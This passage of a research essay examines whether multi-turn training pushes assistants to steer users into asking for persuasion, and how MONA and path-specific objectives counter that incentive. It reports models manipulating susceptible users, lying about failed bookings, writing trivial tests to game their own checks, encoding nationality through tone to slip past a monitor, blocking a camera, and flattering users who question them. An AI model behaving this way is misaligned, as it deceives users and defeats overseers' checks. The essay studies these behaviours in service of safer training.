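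Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users in the therapy conversations who rewarded encouragement, since it was unrealistic to assume that all of them would. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. At first, the model could identify gullible users from notes about their character. In a later test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to use that instead. In another test, half of the users were susceptible, and they began with the same messages as the others, so the model had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

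An average over all users could therefore hide the problem under a request rule. If an assistant steered only 2% of its users towards making a request, the share of all users who made one would rise by at most two percentage points.

Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, although it improved the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Those benchmarks had mostly failed to detect the harmful models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored no differently than before training.

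They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tested a general instruction to identify harm, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale, and also tried using the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. A filter that removes openly leading offers from an assistant's training data could likewise miss remarks that lead to requests less obviously.

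The advice conversations come closest to an induced request. The model's first reply changed what the user did next, which raised the ratings of later replies. But the user chose to gamble or smoke, not to ask the assistant for persuasion. Williams and colleagues did not count requests for influence or impose a request rule, and neither did Kasirzadeh and Evans in their simulation of polarising recommendations. None of these experiments measured induced requests. They show that a model can learn to change users to get better ratings, which makes induced requests plausible, but they don't show how often training would produce them.

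We can also learn little from these results about long conversations. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and did not produce much more harm than training with one or two steps. They attributed this to their training method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods improved. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) later found that agents improved mainly at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and less at choosing individual actions. Those agents were completing tasks, not persuading users, but the finding suggests that training can now shape behaviour across many steps, which is some reason to take Williams and colleagues' expectation seriously.

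### Training each reply without later rewards

If later rewards create the incentive, one remedy is to stop them from reaching earlier replies. The obvious cost is that the assistant may no longer learn to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some planning, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. For an assistant in conversation, it would work as follows:

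1. The assistant writes a reply.
2. An evaluator scores the reply's immediate quality, r^I.
3. An approver estimates how useful the reply will be for the rest of the conversation, without seeing what happens next. This estimate is the approval reward, r^A.
4. Training adjusts the assistant to maximise r^I + r^A for that reply, as if the conversation ended there.
5. The user answers, and the process starts again for the next reply.

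At step 4, ordinary reinforcement learning would add the real rewards of the later replies. MONA uses the approver's estimate instead, so any foresight the assistant learns has to make sense to the approver.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the graphical test for control incentives from the previous sections. They prove that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the immediate state and the two rewards for its current action. In the diagram of the conversation, the first reply A1 can still affect the request R, and R can still affect the score of the second reply. But MONA does not train A1 to increase that later score, so the path from A1 through R no longer ends in a relevant reward.

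In the worked example, if the approver gives both openings the same approval, the neutral opening beats the leading one by 0.5, the penalty for leading. The second reply can still earn 10 for persuasion the user requested, so the assistant still learns to help the smoker who asks for help quitting. The neutral opening's advantage depends on scoring the first reply before the user answers. If the developer treats the two turns as one step, or waits for the user's answer before setting the approval, the incentive to use the leading opening returns.

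### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In each, an early action could make a later reward easier to get in a way the designers did not want. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model.

In the programming test, the model first wrote ten tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. The code was scored by how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting task, it tested only an already sorted list and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, its code scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones.

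The loan test is closer to a leading remark. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

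0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit without triggering the monitor because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the summary described the Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low but stressed how little disposable income the English applicant had. Changing the nationality changed the decision. With MONA, the model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect.

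A remark to the man with the CV could pass a monitor in the same way, since its wording may be harmless and its effect may appear only in the next turn. But the experiment does not show that the monitor caused the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

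The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for both, but an agent trained with MONA did not. In a further test, MONA removed this behaviour from an agent that had already learned it, although the published result is from the run with the highest reward out of three.

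*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast from the released data: 91.5% of ordinary runs exploited the reward, compared with none of those using MONA and an ideal approver. It then replaced the ideal approver with learned ones. The best learned approver also prevented the exploit, but the agent did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the ideal approver. The training budget was small, and the paper attributes the low figure to too little optimisation. But an agent that does almost nothing will also not exploit its reward, so a test of an assistant trained with MONA should measure useful help as well as induced requests.

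### The cost in performance

MONA will generally earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it does not maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go program. Human experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an approver would probably not have rewarded it. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, except perhaps where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. They advised developers to increase monitoring first.

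Under MONA, an assistant would probably lose some useful behaviour that depends on the next turn. The finding that multi-step training mainly improves long tasks and recovery from errors suggests that this loss could be significant, although that study did not test MONA. For example, ordinary multi-turn training can teach an assistant to ask clarifying questions by rewarding the better results that follow. Under MONA, the assistant learns to ask only if the approver recognises that the question is useful.

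An approver can easily recognise many such questions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approver's estimates accurately reflect how an expert policy would continue, MONA does at least as well as that expert on the original reward. In Camera Dropbox, the agent could still do well with noisy approval if the training horizon was somewhat longer, but a longer horizon brings back the original risk.

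### How an approver can reward leading openings

An approver who predicts later scores can restore the incentive to induce a request. Suppose the approver in the worked example correctly predicts the score of the second reply and uses it as the approval. The neutral opening gets 0 + 2.8 = 2.8, and the leading opening gets −0.5 + 6.8 = 6.3. These totals are the same as under ordinary training, so the assistant again learns the leading opening, even though the approver didn't wait to see whether the user would ask. The leading opening would still score higher if the approver counted only slightly more than an eighth of the predicted score.

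Farquhar and colleagues prove in general that MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward if the approval equals the later reward that an optimal policy can expect. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. Under a request rule, it is also a reason for caution, because the original reward may favour induced requests.

They rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. One of the safest is to have a person judge whether the action would help if that person had to finish the task. The next is to have a person predict how useful the action will be when the agent continues. Handing the prediction to a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. In the loan test, traders might notice that the tone of a summary revealed nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object.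 A forecaster trained on past conversations could similarly learn that remarks about career stagnation precede high ratings.

Completing the episode in simulation is riskier still. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test by giving the summary to a frozen copy of a model and using its decision to set the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen model's decisions through tone, and nationality affected them again. The equivalent for an assistant would be to let a simulated user answer each opening and then score the rest of the conversation. If the simulated user can ask for persuasion, training can again reward the assistant for inducing that request, even though the method is an attractive way to value clarifying questions automatically.

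Even a careful human approver may reward the remark to the man with the CV because it seems perceptive. MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step, including flattery and agreement with the user's opinions, and it leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approver. Most of the therapy results that Williams and colleagues report would therefore still occur under MONA, since a single reply earned the rating. MONA also does not guarantee protection against longer exploits, because an agent can find one by chance if the exploit's first step scores well on its own.

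A designer can reduce these risks by telling the approver what to value. The approver could credit a question for helping with the CV but not for the chance that it leads the man to ask for something else. That would protect many clarifying questions, but it would undervalue an unrequested remark that the user needs to hear, such as the warning about his passport. The approver would have to judge that warning by how much it would help the man if he never asked to be persuaded of anything.

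## Evidence from assistants in use

Assistants already on the market often prompt users to ask for more. A prompted follow-up counts as an induced request if the user would not have made it without the prompting and is asking for influence, not just a fact or a recipe. It also shows the incentive at work only if something in the assistant's development favoured the prompting because it leads to requests. The known cases meet some of these conditions, but none clearly meets them all.

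### ChatGPT's teasers

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI updated the most-used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), includes sample answers from the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. Both models answered a question about the biggest baseball signing of the winter and then added a hook. GPT-5.2 offered to explain whether the deal improved competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". GPT-5.3 offered to explain why the off-season had felt quiet, which it called an interesting signal about the sport's future.

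Four days later, users on Reddit were complaining about stronger versions. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" without saying what it was. Some users said that the promised information never came. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Now Withholds Answers to Bait Users Into Follow-Up Prompts* reports that another user asked for cars that met certain requirements. ChatGPT listed some, then offered to name three even better ones if asked. If the report is accurate, the user had to ask twice for the same thing.

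TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* gives the clearest account of a user being drawn in by an assistant's follow-up suggestions. The writer asked what a heart valve replacement involves and got a full answer, followed by a list of further topics. The list included famous people who had had the operation, with the remark that there were "quite a few". He writes that he would happily have stopped after the answer, but he began to wonder who they were and spent half an hour reading about celebrities.

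He said he would not have asked without the teaser. But he asked for facts, and ChatGPT did not try to change his mind about anything. If the list had included an offer to talk him into having the operation, and he had accepted out of the same curiosity, his reply would have been an induced request for influence.

On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", giving "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" as examples. OpenAI did not explain where the phrasing came from. In May, it was still promising "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions" with the release of *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

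Users had some control over follow-up suggestions. The TechRadar writer found a switch for them in the mobile app, and on the website he reduced the teasers with a standing instruction to end answers cleanly. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a settings switch did nothing, but an instruction never to end a response with a question worked.

### The dispute over the cause

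MediaCat UK offered several guesses about why ChatGPT used such hooks. Perhaps longer conversations would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers, and the newest model was designed to handle them. Or perhaps people in testing had asked more follow-up questions when they saw the hooks, and the system had learned to produce more of them. Multi-turn training makes this last mechanism possible. OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

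OpenAI had earlier written, "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT", in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*. According to 9to5Mac (2025), OpenAI measures success by return visits instead of session length. A teaser that brings a user back the next day would count as success by that measure. After withdrawing an overly flattering update in 2025, OpenAI also promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It could have held these aims sincerely while some part of its training still rewarded teasers.

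A forum post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, argues that the teasers come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, rather than from reinforcement learning. The question "How can I rake my yard?" was known to draw teasers on the ChatGPT site, but none appeared when the author put it to GPT-5 models 450 times without a system prompt. In a further 864 runs, the author put random questions from Alpaca Eval, a public set of test instructions, to eight models from three companies. The author again found no teasers, but in three cases had to overrule the language model that graded the answers.

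The timing also suggested that the teasers came from the models' instructions rather than their training. On the ChatGPT site, the raking question still produced a teaser on 16 March but not on 17 March. Judging from users' posts, several models had also started and stopped producing teasers at about the same time. Training would be unlikely to cause such simultaneous changes in separately trained models, whereas a company can edit all their instructions at once. OpenAI does sometimes change a model's tone by editing its instructions. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating the model's system prompt.

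The zeros are good evidence that the models did not often produce teasers without a system prompt. If the true rate had been 1%, a run of 450 answers would have contained no teaser only about once in a hundred attempts. But the same test found many milder offers to do extra, related work:

| Model, without a system prompt | Runs | Answers with an unrequested offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
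| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

If an assistant may influence users only on request, these offers matter more than the teasers, because an offer to argue for something can prompt a request without a cliffhanger. These models had no system prompt, so they probably learned to make offers in training. They could have learned this from example answers that people wrote, rather than from reinforcement learning.

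The test also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of the teasers. The author accepts that it may have left a hidden tendency that the system prompt then brought out. Only OpenAI could do all the runs needed to separate the two causes. It would have to run the same model on ChatGPT's March system prompt, both with and without the suspect lines, then repeat both runs on a copy saved before reinforcement learning.

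Even if the system prompt was the only cause, the incentive could still have existed. A company can try several system prompts on live users and keep the one that makes people write back most often. The model's weights don't change, but the prompt affects users' requests, which affect the score the company uses to choose a prompt. In a causal influence diagram, the prompt would be the decision node. OpenAI tunes some settings by experiment, and in January 2026 it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time after observing that users preferred faster replies. There is no evidence that it chose teasers this way, but a designer who checks only the training code would miss the possibility.

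### What a request to check an answer permits

Another study found that assistants responded with persuasion when users had asked for something else. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes research by Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues on 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

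Many of the prompts asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion. It first responded with more statistics supporting its recommendation, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes as flooding the user with "unrequested data". If a consultant pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered him and assured him of its effort, but kept its conclusion. When the doubts continued, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user.

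A user who asks "Can you justify that?" wants to see the reasons so that he can judge them. His request permits an argument, even a forceful one, but not flattery, which gives him nothing to judge. A program that treats his question as a request for influence would find nothing wrong with the flattery. A request to check the figures permits less, because it leaves open whether the recommendation is right. An assistant that responds by defending the recommendation has not done what the user asked.

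A request node with only two values, asked and not asked, is therefore too coarse. It would have to record what the user asked for, such as a check, a set of reasons or active persuasion, so that the scorer could withhold credit for any influence beyond that. Otherwise an assistant could get permission just by telling the man with the CV that his current job "may be a problem", without explaining. He would almost certainly ask why, and the scorer would treat that question as permission to talk him into resigning.

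The BCG study is weak evidence about current assistants. Downes objects that it used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend their own approach against a professor. If there was no correct answer, GPT-4 was not wrong to hold its position, though the flattery would still be a fault. OpenAI withdrew its 2025 update because it agreed with users too readily, so later models may not argue back as GPT-4 did.

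The published sample sizes also differ. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, of whom only 72 tried to check the answers, which may explain the difference. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes the behaviour to a design meant to keep people using the product. Conversation logs alone can't establish this because they don't record what training rewarded. The consultants received influence after deciding for themselves to question the answer, so this is not evidence of induced requests.

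### Follow-up questions that a company has written

Some assistants display prepared follow-up questions that the user can send with a click. Under a request rule, the click would count as the user's request, even though someone else chose the question and its wording. A company can also sell the choice of question. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) mentions that the AI search company Perplexity has launched an experiment with sponsored follow-up prompts. Most popular search engines, by contrast, have policies against letting commercial interests shape the queries they suggest.

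Bhawalkar and colleagues work out how a platform could auction such a question together with the advertisement that follows it. In their example, a user who asks about running shoes is equally likely to run on trails or roads, and equally likely to be a beginner or experienced. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes, values a sale at $50, and would sell to 90% of experienced trail runners and 30% of beginner trail runners. The other sells road shoes for beginners, values a sale at $30, and would sell to 80% of beginner road runners and 40% of experienced road runners. Neither advertiser would sell to runners who use the other surface.

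With no question, the trail advertiser has the more valuable ad, at 0.3 × $50 = $15, because it would sell to 30% of all users. If the platform displays "I am looking for trail running shoes", the half who run on trails click, and the trail ad is then worth 0.6 × $50 = $30. The other half do not click, and the road ad is worth 0.6 × $30 = $18. The average rises to

0.5 × $30 + 0.5 × $18 = $24

The question adds $9 per user because the platform uses it to decide which ad to display. In the auction that Bhawalkar and colleagues favour, part of an advertiser's payment depends on how much its bid affected the choice of question, so the advertiser pays for influence over what the user will ask. The user's benefit enters the platform's objective only insofar as it makes a sale more likely.

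Their model treats the user's intent as exogenous, so a click can only reveal what he already wanted. Suppose instead that the suggestion persuades a share q of road runners, beginners and experienced alike, to take up trail running and click. The average value then becomes

0.5 × (1 + q) × $30 + 0.5 × (1 − q) × $18 = $24 + $6q

If a fifth of the road runners changed their minds, the average would rise to $25.20. The auction would reward a question for changing what people want as well as for revealing it, and the advertisers' figures would not distinguish between the two effects. Bhawalkar and colleagues warn that letting advertisers steer conversations requires "utmost care" and say they are not describing their employers' plans.

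A sponsored question that asked the assistant to recommend or argue for something could come very close to an induced request. The motive would also be clear, because an advertiser would have paid for the request. But this is a theoretical model, and it doesn't measure how many people click on a question they would never have typed.

### How clarifying questions steer a choice

Shopping assistants that ask questions and then recommend a product have a measured effect on what people choose. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a hypothetical purchase. Participants talked to an assistant based on GPT-4, then chose between two products. The researchers instructed the assistant to ask about each person's preferences and subtly steer them towards one product without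 lying. The favoured product varied between groups, either at random or by design.

About 36% of participants would have changed their choice if the assistant had steered them the other way. Afterwards, 39% said they had not noticed any steering. In that group, 76% chose product A when the assistant favoured it, compared with 31% when it favoured product B. Those who had noticed the steering were less affected but not fully protected, with 67% choosing product A when the assistant favoured it and 37% when it favoured product B.

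Werner and colleagues also imagine a chatbot helping a user plan a weekend trip nearby. The chatbot mentions that the weather there is unpredictable and that more attractive places are a short flight away. Once the user is interested, it directs him to an affiliated travel agent. The remark about the weather, like the one about long stays in one job, gives the user a new reason to want what the assistant can provide.

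In the experiment, however, the assistant had instructions to steer from the start, so the results show influence that nobody had to request. They also show what a model can do when told to steer, but not what it learns from a reward. Werner and colleagues compared steering in one direction with steering in the other, so the 36% does not measure the difference from a neutral assistant.

An assistant's questions may partly steer the user's choice. Martino Banchio, an economist writing for Bocconi University, gives the example of a user who requests a restaurant and is asked about meat or fish, style and budget. He argues that the choice and order of these questions narrow the options, although the user still makes the final decision. This helps users when the assistant's goals match theirs, but it can mislead them if the platform earns more from a particular restaurant.

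Banchio's theoretical research with colleagues at Stanford and Reddit found that an assistant steers users more reliably if it varies its approach at random. A waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish will persuade only some customers, and he can't tell in advance which ones. Random variation also makes steering harder to detect, since a tester who runs a conversation only once may see a harmless order of questions.

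Research on training assistants to ask better questions depends on an assumption about whether a question reveals a wish or creates one. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users whose vague wishes become definite when the assistant mentions a suitable option. In the model, the assistant can only bring out wishes that the user was already disposed to have. The paper acknowledges that real users may form their wishes entirely through the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over them.

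*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) uses a language model to play a shopper whose intent can change after each exchange. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models decisions made without direct knowledge of the state of the world, which here includes what the shopper wants.) The shopper may only answer questions and may not ask the assistant anything. To use this simulator to test a rule that allows influence only on request, a designer would first have to remove that restriction.

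Users often decline the direction an assistant suggests. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) studied conversations in which an agent helped people think through a decision by pointing to aspects they had neglected. Users chose the agent's suggested direction in 105 of 232 cases (45.3%). When they chose differently, they turned to another neglected aspect 45.7% of the time, stayed with the aspect that had dominated so far 41.7% of the time, and otherwise ended the conversation.

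Users moved away from the dominant aspect in 160 of the 215 cases where the conversation continued. The paper concludes that the agent influenced whether people broadened their thinking, even though they often chose the direction themselves. Some users would probably have moved on without the agent, so the figure overstates its effect. The result is still a useful check on simulated users who accept almost every offer, and it suggests that counting only accepted offers would miss part of an assistant's influence.

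### No known case under a request rule

None of these assistants had to wait for a request before trying to persuade users. The shopping assistant steered people from the start, and GPT-4 argued with the consultants without being asked. These assistants had nothing to gain by getting permission, so the lack of documented cases of assistants seeking it is only weak evidence that training would not produce an assistant that does.

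The teasers show that a few words at the end of an answer can lead someone to ask a question he had not intended to ask, but they are not evidence that an assistant allowed to influence users only on request would lead them to ask for influence, either. People may be much more careful about asking a machine to change their minds than about asking it for the names of celebrities. To find out, a developer would need to run an assistant that persuades only on request and measure its request uplift, meaning how much more often its users ask for influence than users of a neutral assistant do.

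## Scoring replies with the request held fixed

Under MONA, no later reward counts toward an earlier reply, so an assistant gets credit for a clarifying question only if the approver recognises its value. A developer can instead use the path-specific objective to remove only the part of the later reward that depends on whether the user asked for influence. Farquhar and colleagues proposed this objective in 2022, three years before MONA, for delicate states in general. They did not discuss requests, but a request fits their description of a delicate state because it is hard to say how often users ought to ask for persuasion, and an assistant can easily affect how often they do.

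### The path-specific objective

A medical researcher may want to know how much a drug lowers blood pressure other than by causing weight loss. Statisticians call this a path-specific effect, because it includes the drug's effect along some causal paths but not others. To calculate one, the researcher compares an action with a default action and lets the difference between them spread only along the permitted paths. Along the forbidden paths, variables keep the values they would have had under the default.

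Farquhar and colleagues turn this effect into a training objective. For each candidate action, training uses the reward

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

where

- U is the total reward;
- a is the candidate action, such as a reply the assistant might write;
- ā is the default action, which serves as the comparison;
- π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards;
- Z is the delicate state, and Z_ā is the value Z would have had under the default action;
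- ε is the background randomness, such as the mood the user happens to be in.

This is the reward for taking action a in a world where the delicate state develops as if the agent had taken ā. Training maximises the average of this reward over ε. The full definition also subtracts the reward of the default action, but this is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one scores highest.

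The definition of a control incentive uses the same substitution to detect an incentive, while a path-specific objective trains the agent on the result of the substitution. In the diagram of this training, no path leads from the action to Z, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem rules out a control incentive on Z regardless of the numerical values in the model.

The agent also does not learn to keep the delicate state constant. This matters for a request rule because a penalty on requests would teach an assistant to discourage them, including the smoker's request for help quitting. Under a path-specific objective, the assistant has no reason to make requests more or less common.

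### Applying it to the request

To use the objective for a request rule, the developer treats the request node R as the delicate state. For each candidate reply, training then works as follows:

1. The developer's program chooses a value for R without looking at the candidate reply.
2. A simulated user continues the conversation, but asks for influence only if the chosen value says so.
3. The scorer rates the conversation and credits the result to the candidate reply.

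If the chosen value is a probability, the program can run the conversation once with a request and once without, then average the two scores, weighted by that probability.

In the running example, ordinary help scores 2 and requested persuasion scores 10, while the leading opening costs 0.5 and raises the share of users who ask from 10% to 60%. Holding the request fixed reverses the result of ordinary training:

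| Value of the request in training | Neutral opening | Leading opening |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the user really does | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Fixed at "not asked" | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at a 10% chance of asking | 2.8 | 2.3 |

In ordinary training, the leading opening scores 3.5 more than the neutral one. It gains 0.5 × 8 = 4 through the request, because the share of users who ask rises by 50 percentage points and each request is worth 8. It loses 0.5 through its effect on the first reply. The path-specific objective leaves out the gain of 4 and keeps the loss of 0.5. For any fixed probability p of a request, the neutral opening then scores 2 + 8p and the leading one scores 2 + 8p − 0.5.

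The objective still gives credit for other effects on later turns. Suppose a third opening asks the man which job his CV is for. The question costs 0.5 because it delays the work, but it raises the value of ordinary help in the second reply from 2 to 4 and leaves the share of users who ask for persuasion at 10%. With the request fixed at 10%, this opening scores

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.5 = 4.1

and beats both others. It would also earn 4.1 in ordinary training, but there it would lose to the leading opening's 6.3.

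The chosen value has to replace the real request everywhere, not only where the scorer checks whether the user asked. If the simulated user can still ask freely, the assistant would see a real request and respond with persuasion. If the reward also depends on what the user ends up believing or doing, an opening that led the user to ask would again earn credit for the request it produced.

### Choosing a baseline

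The baseline is the value that replaces the real request. Farquhar and colleagues require that it not depend on anything the candidate action affects, because otherwise the incentive returns. They also require that it not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges would then no longer apply.

A developer can easily break the first condition by accident when training a program to estimate from a transcript how likely the user is to ask. If the program's input includes the candidate reply as well as the earlier messages, a leading opening in the reply will raise the estimate, and the reply will get credit that the baseline is meant to prevent.

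Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline, one of which has two versions, so there are four options when they are applied to requests. The 5% in the third row is invented.

| Baseline | Request value for the first reply | Neutral opening | Leading opening | Credit for persuasion after a later request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the conversation | Not asked | 2 | 1.5 | None |
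| Value at the current turn | Not asked | 2 | 1.5 | Full |
| Rule for how requests usually arise | 5% ask | 2.4 | 1.9 | Full |
| Request expected under a neutral assistant | 10% ask | 2.8 | 2.3 | Full |

All four make the neutral opening win by 0.5, but the first two lead to very different assistants. Suppose the smoker opens by asking what cigarettes cost in a year, sees the figure, and then asks the assistant to talk her into quitting. If the baseline is the value before the conversation, she is scored as someone who has not asked. Persuading her adds nothing to the score, so the assistant learns to give her ordinary help. The same happens to every user who asks after the conversation has begun, however genuine the request. A developer can soften this by reading the value just after the user's opening message, before the assistant can affect it. That would protect people who open with a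 request, but not the smoker, who asks later.

When the request is held fixed at its value at the current turn, the program updates the baseline before each reply. When it scores the first reply, the smoker hasn't asked yet, so that reply gets no credit for leading to a request. When it scores the second, the smoker has asked, so persuasion earns the full 10. The assistant learns to act on requests without learning to seek them. But it will act on any request, including one that its own earlier reply produced by accident.

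Farquhar and colleagues call both of these a fixed state. They use the initial state as the example in their text, but the state at the current step in their summary of the formulas. They regard a fixed state as a rough substitute, suitable when the state changes little. The frozen model of preferences that Everitt and colleagues proposed for the content recommender is another example of a fixed state.

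A rule for how requests usually arise lets the request change somewhat. For instance, the rule could give the share of people bringing a CV to a human careers adviser who then ask the adviser to push them. To set the rule, the developer needs data that the assistant has not influenced, which will become harder to find as more people take such questions to assistants.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the last option the most principled. The developer specifies a neutral assistant, simulates how the conversation would continue with it, and uses the resulting requests as the baseline. Both forecasts start from the current turn, so a request the user has already made still counts.

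The baseline probability of a request also affects how much the assistant prepares for one. Suppose that asking the man about his savings lowers the assistant's score by 0.5 but raises the value of later persuasion from 10 to 13. If the baseline probability is p, asking changes the expected score by 3p − 0.5, which is a gain only if p is above one in six. The assistant would not ask at 10%, but at 30% it would, and it would collect material for persuading people most of whom never want it. A baseline of "not asked" rules out all such preparation, even where it would help those who ask on their own.

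### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in two simulations. The first was the ice-cream example, in which the delicate state is the position of the person who blocks the short way. The agent's options have these results:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
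| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0, and the person lands in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short route and earns 10. To judge the result, Farquhar and colleagues calculated a second score that subtracts 11 for a push, which gives this agent −1. In such a simple case, a designer could add that penalty to the reward, but for a delicate state the designer would not know what penalty to set.

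The agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way and earns 1 on both scores. Training evaluates a push by calculating the rest of the episode as if the person were still on the path. The short way is then still blocked, so the agent gains nothing by pushing.

They then gave the agent a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by mistake, then took the short way because the path was clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and its score with the penalty for pushing was 0.9. An agent that refused to take the short way after an accidental push would have scored lower, because it would have received the penalty without the benefit of the shorter route. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable.

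The flexible agent needs a baseline that follows the current position. If the baseline had stayed at "on the path", the short way would have scored nothing even with the person in the river, and the agent would have taken the long way. The same difference in baselines determines whether the smoker gets help when she asks.

But an accidental request differs from an accidental push because most of the harm is still to come. Once the person is in the river, walking past does him no further harm. When a stray remark has led the man with the CV to ask for persuasion, he may lose his job if the assistant persuades him. A baseline that follows the current turn would train the assistant to do so.

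A stricter version of the neutral-assistant baseline would avoid this. Instead of starting from the current turn, the program could ask whether the user would have made the request if a neutral assistant had handled the conversation from the beginning. In the running example, 60 of every 100 users ask after the leading opening, and 10 of them would have asked anyway. If persuasion earns 10 with those users and nothing with the rest, its average score after a leading opening is

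(10 ÷ 60) × 10 ≈ 1.7

Ordinary help scores 2, so the assistant learns not to persuade after a leading opening. After a neutral opening, everyone who asks to be persuaded would have asked anyway, and persuasion still scores 10.

The drawback is that 10 people with a genuine wish go without help because the assistant can't tell them from the other 50. The calculation also becomes less reliable as the conversation gets longer, because by the tenth message a neutral assistant might have been discussing something else. Farquhar and colleagues attribute an earlier method's poor results in tasks with many steps to a baseline that drifts from the real situation in this way.

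### Why an effect can remain without an incentive

The second simulation was a content recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the recommender picks an article for each user in a sample and earns 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. By assumption, users also become more interested in the type of article they have just seen.

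A population of recommenders learns from clicks in 20 copies of this environment over 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, the program replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. This selection favours recommenders that keep predictable users active and make their tastes even more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the view that a recommender may win loyalty by giving good service. They changed the score that decides which recommenders survive, calculating it as if preferences had followed a baseline. They tried three:

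- preferences as they were at the start;
- preferences under a policy that recommends articles at random;
- preferences under a rule by which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at each step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts. The random-policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

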